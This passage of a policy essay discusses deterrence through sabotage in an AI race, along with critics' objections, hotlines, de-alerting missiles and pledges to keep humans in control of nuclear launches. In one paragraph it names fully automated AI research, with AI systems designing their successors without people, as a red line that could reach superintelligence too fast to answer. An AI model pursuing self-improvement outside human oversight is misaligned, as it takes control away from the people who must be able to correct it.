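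Deterring a rival may require a high chance of sabotage. Suppose success is worth 100 to the rival and the attempt costs 10. If sabotage only ends the project, the rival will try unless the chance of sabotage is at least 90%. Adding a penalty of 50 to the sabotage lowers that threshold to 60%. If the chance of sabotage is only 22%, the penalty would have to be about 300, three times the value of success.

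This supports an objection by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that stops its project because of the threat loses it just as it would through sabotage, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat could be useful even if it does not stop the project, because it could push the rival towards less dangerous methods and force it to spend money on protection. If the rival refused to negotiate, others would also learn how far it was prepared to go. That may be right, but slowing a project achieves less than preventing it.

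In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that a rival's progress in AI is hard to detect. Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress may come from better algorithms. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that surprised American officials in January 2025. Work spread over many laboratories is harder to watch, and spies who can measure a rival's progress may also be able to steal its work.

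Arnold also warns of a spiral in which a state that thinks its rival is about to sabotage its AI project may attack first, and the rival knows this. This is Schelling's reciprocal fear again, with AI projects as the targets. A false alarm could start the spiral, for example if a country buys chips for an ordinary cloud service and its rival mistakes the purchase for a bid for superintelligence.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race and would exist without their proposal. They want states to agree on warning steps, discuss which activities would provoke sabotage, and eventually inspect each other's data centres. Their clearest red line is fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without people. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks this could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks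 and Khoja say most projections estimate that it would take months to years. Whether the proposal would work depends heavily on who is right, as the 45-day and 180-day examples show.

It also requires the projects to stay vulnerable. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, large data centres are hard to hide underground because of their size and heat, and security at most laboratories is weak. But when a company protects its models from theft, it also protects them from sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if covert sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

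Some researchers at RAND prefer an approach closer to second-strike capability. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest deterring conflict by making a country resilient, drawing on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also favours resilience, together with mutual restraint. A state that could withstand a rival's temporary lead would have less reason to attack on uncertain evidence. But nobody knows whether any amount of resilience would be enough against superintelligence.

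### Giving people more time

During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American officials took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments set up a direct teleprinter line the following year. Such a line lets a leader ask about an alarm before responding, but the answer helps only if the leader believes it, and a state that had really attacked would also say the alarm was false.

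Advance notice to other countries helps, provided it reaches the right people. Norway told Russia before launching a scientific rocket in January 1995, but the message never got to the Russian radar crews. They took the rocket for a possible missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before they could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

States could also take missiles off high alert so that nobody could launch them for hours or days. This would give people time to discover a false alarm, much as a trading halt gives investors time to look at prices. The main objection is that in a crisis each side might rush to put its missiles back on alert before the other did, reviving the fear of a first strike. The measure is therefore safest for states that also have weapons hidden at sea.

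Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. The American and Chinese presidents agreed on this principle in November 2024. Such pledges rule out a fully automatic launch, but an AI system could still produce the warning and the list of options that a leader sees. The pledges also don't set a minimum time for the decision, so a person could be in control and still have only minutes, as Petrov did.

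Other states can't easily check these promises, because software that waits for a person's approval looks the same from outside as software that doesn't. Horowitz adds that the states least sure of their second strike, which have the most reason to automate, may be the least willing to sign. He suggests an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on a Cold War agreement about encounters between American and Soviet ships. Governments would share information about their systems and tell each other about accidents. That could keep a rival from mistaking a software fault for an attack, at least in peacetime, when the rival is more likely to believe the explanation.

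Governments have met in Geneva since 2014 to discuss rules on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. The talks require consensus, so a single government can block a text. The United States and Russia have resisted a binding treaty.
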